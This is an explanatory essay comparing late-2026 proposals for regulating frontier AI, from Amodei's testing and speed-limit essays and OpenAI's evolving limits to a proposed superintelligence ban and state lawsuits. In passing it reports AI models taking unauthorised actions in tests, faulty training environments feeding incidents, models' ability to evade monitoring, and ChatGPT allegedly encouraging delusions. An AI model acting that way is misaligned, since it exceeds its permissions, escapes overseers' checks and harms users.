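Dario Amodei of Anthropic has openly changed his advice on AI law. His June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* explains why the company at first wanted only transparency. Anthropic already suspected in 2023 and 2024 that AI would become powerful enough to reshape politics, as nuclear weapons had. But nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so a detailed law might have required useless work and missed the real dangers. Anthropic had seen this happen with its own voluntary safety policy. Amodei writes that if a company commits to a rigid list of requirements, those that turn out to matter very little are likely to take up 95% of the effort. A company can revise such a list much more easily than a legislature can amend a statute.

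Amodei had mixed feelings about SB 1047 for this reason. Anthropic later supported SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315.

In June, Amodei wrote that the evidence had changed. His main example was Claude Mythos Preview, whose ability to find and exploit software flaws showed that AI models had become "tools of global and national strategic consequence". He compared frontier AI with cars, aircraft and drugs, which modern economies need but which can kill many people if their makers are careless. Under his proposal, a qualified outside body would have to test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. If a model posed unacceptable risks, the government could block or reverse its release, as aviation authorities can ground an aircraft. To prevent abuse, this power would apply only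 to those four dangers and come with protections against political favouritism.

According to the essay, Amodei's forecast hadn't changed much, because Anthropic had already expected rapid progress. The new evidence was about how capability turns into power. By June a regulator could see one of the dangers and design a test for it, which had been hard to do in 2024. This is a good reason to change one's advice, even for someone with no view on superintelligence.

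The essay was less convincing on timing. Amodei wrote that AI might come to resemble material for nuclear weapons, "perhaps relatively soon", and might then need much stricter rules, but thought policymakers should not act prematurely. Three months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that companies had to slow the improvement of their models, partly because AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer. If Congress had started drafting the aviation-style law that Amodei recommended in June, it would have been working from outdated advice by September. Amodei thinks legislation runs at least a year late, which is a reason to draft the stricter rules before they are needed.

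### Speed limits and Anthropic's delay

On November 30, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) set out five principles for a federal law. Developers would have to assess their models' risks, submit to tests and audits, and give outside evaluators access like an employee's. The law would also limit how fast companies could use AI to improve AI, and would pace the development of frontier models more generally. Amodei still considered a full pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because the technology's benefits are so large.

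The speed limit would be a waiting period between finishing a new model and using it to develop the next one. Amodei proposes a legal requirement of 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself, according to Michael Parekh's newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, which cites Reuters. Suppose a company produces a new generation of models every 120 days and immediately uses each one to develop the next. If no progress were possible during the wait, 14 days would lengthen the cycle by about 12%, and 90 days would lengthen it by 75%. The real effect would be smaller, because people and the previous model could keep working during the wait. Evaluators would still have time to examine each model before the company used it to develop the next.

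Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment (how reliably a model does what its developers intend). Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to safety-related work. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that it had already stopped some training for several weeks in the summer, after its models took unauthorised actions during tests. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay to January.

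Anthropic's six-week pause in pretraining could lose it a good part of any lead it has. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei says that American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, or more than 6–12 months ahead of Chinese models. But the AI Futures Project, in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026), estimated that the pause would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. Other companies are still training models, and Anthropic's own smaller-scale research continues.

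Some critics object to letting companies set the pace at all. In response to Amodei's September essay, Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow and was about to sell shares to the public. A leader can gain from a rule that makes everyone slow down. This is a strong objection to voluntary pacing, but a weaker one to Amodei's November proposals, which would bind Anthropic through a law that others wrote. Amodei also invited scrutiny by giving evaluators access to the company, though a company can abandon a promise to itself whenever keeping it hurts the business.

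### OpenAI's proposal for evolving limits

OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the day of Amodei's essay. Altman and Brockman wrote that it was imperative to keep building smarter AI, but they proposed "evolving limits" on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They said developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. Constantin reported that Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

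The proposal keeps the claim about power that OpenAI made in 2023 but differs from the company's earlier idea of capping yearly growth in capability. A yearly cap gives society a predictable amount of time to adapt, even if safety research makes no progress. An evolving limit ties the pace of development to the safeguards, so development could continue quickly if they improved and would have to stop if they didn't. Downes (2026), in a commentary that shares the post's title, *People must remain in control of the future*, called the evolving limit a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh on the principle, since an if-then rule can bind a company even when the limit may rise later. But OpenAI would have to specify the limits, the safeguards and who judges them before anyone could hold a company to the rule.

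The suggested measure is perplexity, which underlies the loss figures that OpenAI published in November. Pachocki had proposed it for industry-wide limits a week earlier, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). Each laboratory would commit not to go below an agreed loss until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Loss has an advantage over training compute because it also falls when algorithms improve. For this reason, a METR staff member quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase thought loss was a better basis for pacing than compute, though perhaps not exactly the right one.

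With a first limit at a loss of 0.70, for example, safety researchers would have about five months to develop the safeguards if loss kept falling at its 2026 pace, and about eighteen months if it fell at OpenAI's average pace since GPT-4. Loss also doesn't directly measure how AI compares with people, because even small language models already predict text better than humans do, so someone would have to decide which loss corresponds to which degree of superiority.

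On December 4 Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures but gave three objections to basing a limit on loss. The first is that loss does not reflect the effects of reinforcement learning. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports the figures Kaplan used, which rate OpenAI's models on Anthropic's internal capability score.

| Models compared | Pretraining loss | Capability scores |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | Almost the same | 127 and 142.5 |
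| GPT-4.5 and o3 | Lower for GPT-4.5 | 137 and 149 |

A limit on loss would have treated GPT-4o and o1 as equals, and would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

Kaplan also argues that developers could easily evade the limit by changing training so that the loss looks worse but the model is just as good. Finally, if only pretraining counted, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments (simulated tasks in which a model earns rewards), and it has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

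Kaplan proposes tracking three things besides loss: a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These are closer to the dangers the limits are meant to prevent, but a developer can't measure them until it has trained the model. Limits based on them would protect the public from a model's release, but not from what the model might do inside the company. Regulators could reasonably use compute to decide which training runs to watch, loss to follow their progress, and tests of the finished model to decide what its developer may do with it.

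### A ban, or existing law

The most restrictive proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law. Reason magazine's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026) criticises the bill for covering systems that people already use. A ban on superintelligence needs to cover some less capable systems, because otherwise nobody could enforce it until the dangerous system already existed, but lowering the threshold also forbids more ordinary AI.

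Supporters of the ban have to believe that superintelligence may come soon, that it would be extremely dangerous, and that developers are unlikely to make it safe in time. They also have to expect other countries to stop or remain far behind. If Chinese developers are 6–12 months behind, a ban in the United States alone might delay superintelligence by about that much. Casar has since prioritized a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement. This would not affect existing products, but AI already does a growing share of the research at AI companies, so the law would have to specify how much of that research AI may do.

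At the other extreme, governments could rely on laws they already have. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, after Florida did so in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and gave dangerous medical advice, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users. Courts can decide these cases without a forecast because they examine harm that a particular product is alleged to have done. Their decisions can apply to any company, whatever its size or computing power.

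Relying on existing law is reasonable for someone who expects AI's harms to stay limited and recoverable, because judges can adapt old rules as cases arise. It works much less well when a disaster is too large for any company to pay for, or when outsiders never learn what happened inside a laboratory. Amodei therefore wants regulation in addition to liability, and doesn't think obeying an AI law should protect a company from being sued. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that liability is vital but not enough on its own. Both want states to remain free to go beyond a federal law on frontier safety.

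### Positions and the premises behind them

Nearly everyone in the debate accepts that AI capability has grown quickly. The case for stricter rules depends on more of the other premises, and usually on powerful AI arriving sooner.

| Position | Premises it accepts | Rules it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance on existing law | AI does harm of familiar kinds; no forecast needed | Liability, consumer protection and other general law |
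| Narayanan and Kapoor | Capability will keep growing, but will take decades to change society | Resilience, better evidence and no attempt to confine powerful models to a few companies |
| President Trump | AI gives countries great power over rivals; fears of extinction are a "hoax" | A voluntary accord and early access to models, with intervention case by case |
| California, New York and Illinois | Frontier models could soon contribute to a disaster on the scale of a major accident | Published safety plans and incident reports, with audits in Illinois |
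| European Union | The most capable models pose risks to society as a whole | Mandatory testing by developers, large fines and power to withdraw a model |
| Amodei, June 2026 | Growth will continue for at least a year or two, and capability has already become power in hacking | Independent testing, with government power to block or reverse a release |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Also that AI may soon accelerate its own development faster than people can make it safe | Testing plus speed limits on development, but no full pause |
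| OpenAI, November 2026 | Superintelligence could exceed people's ability to control it, but developers can approach it safely in steps | Limits that rise as safeguards improve |
| Sanders and Casar | Superintelligence may come soon and would be too dangerous to build | A ban on superintelligence and a pause in advanced development |
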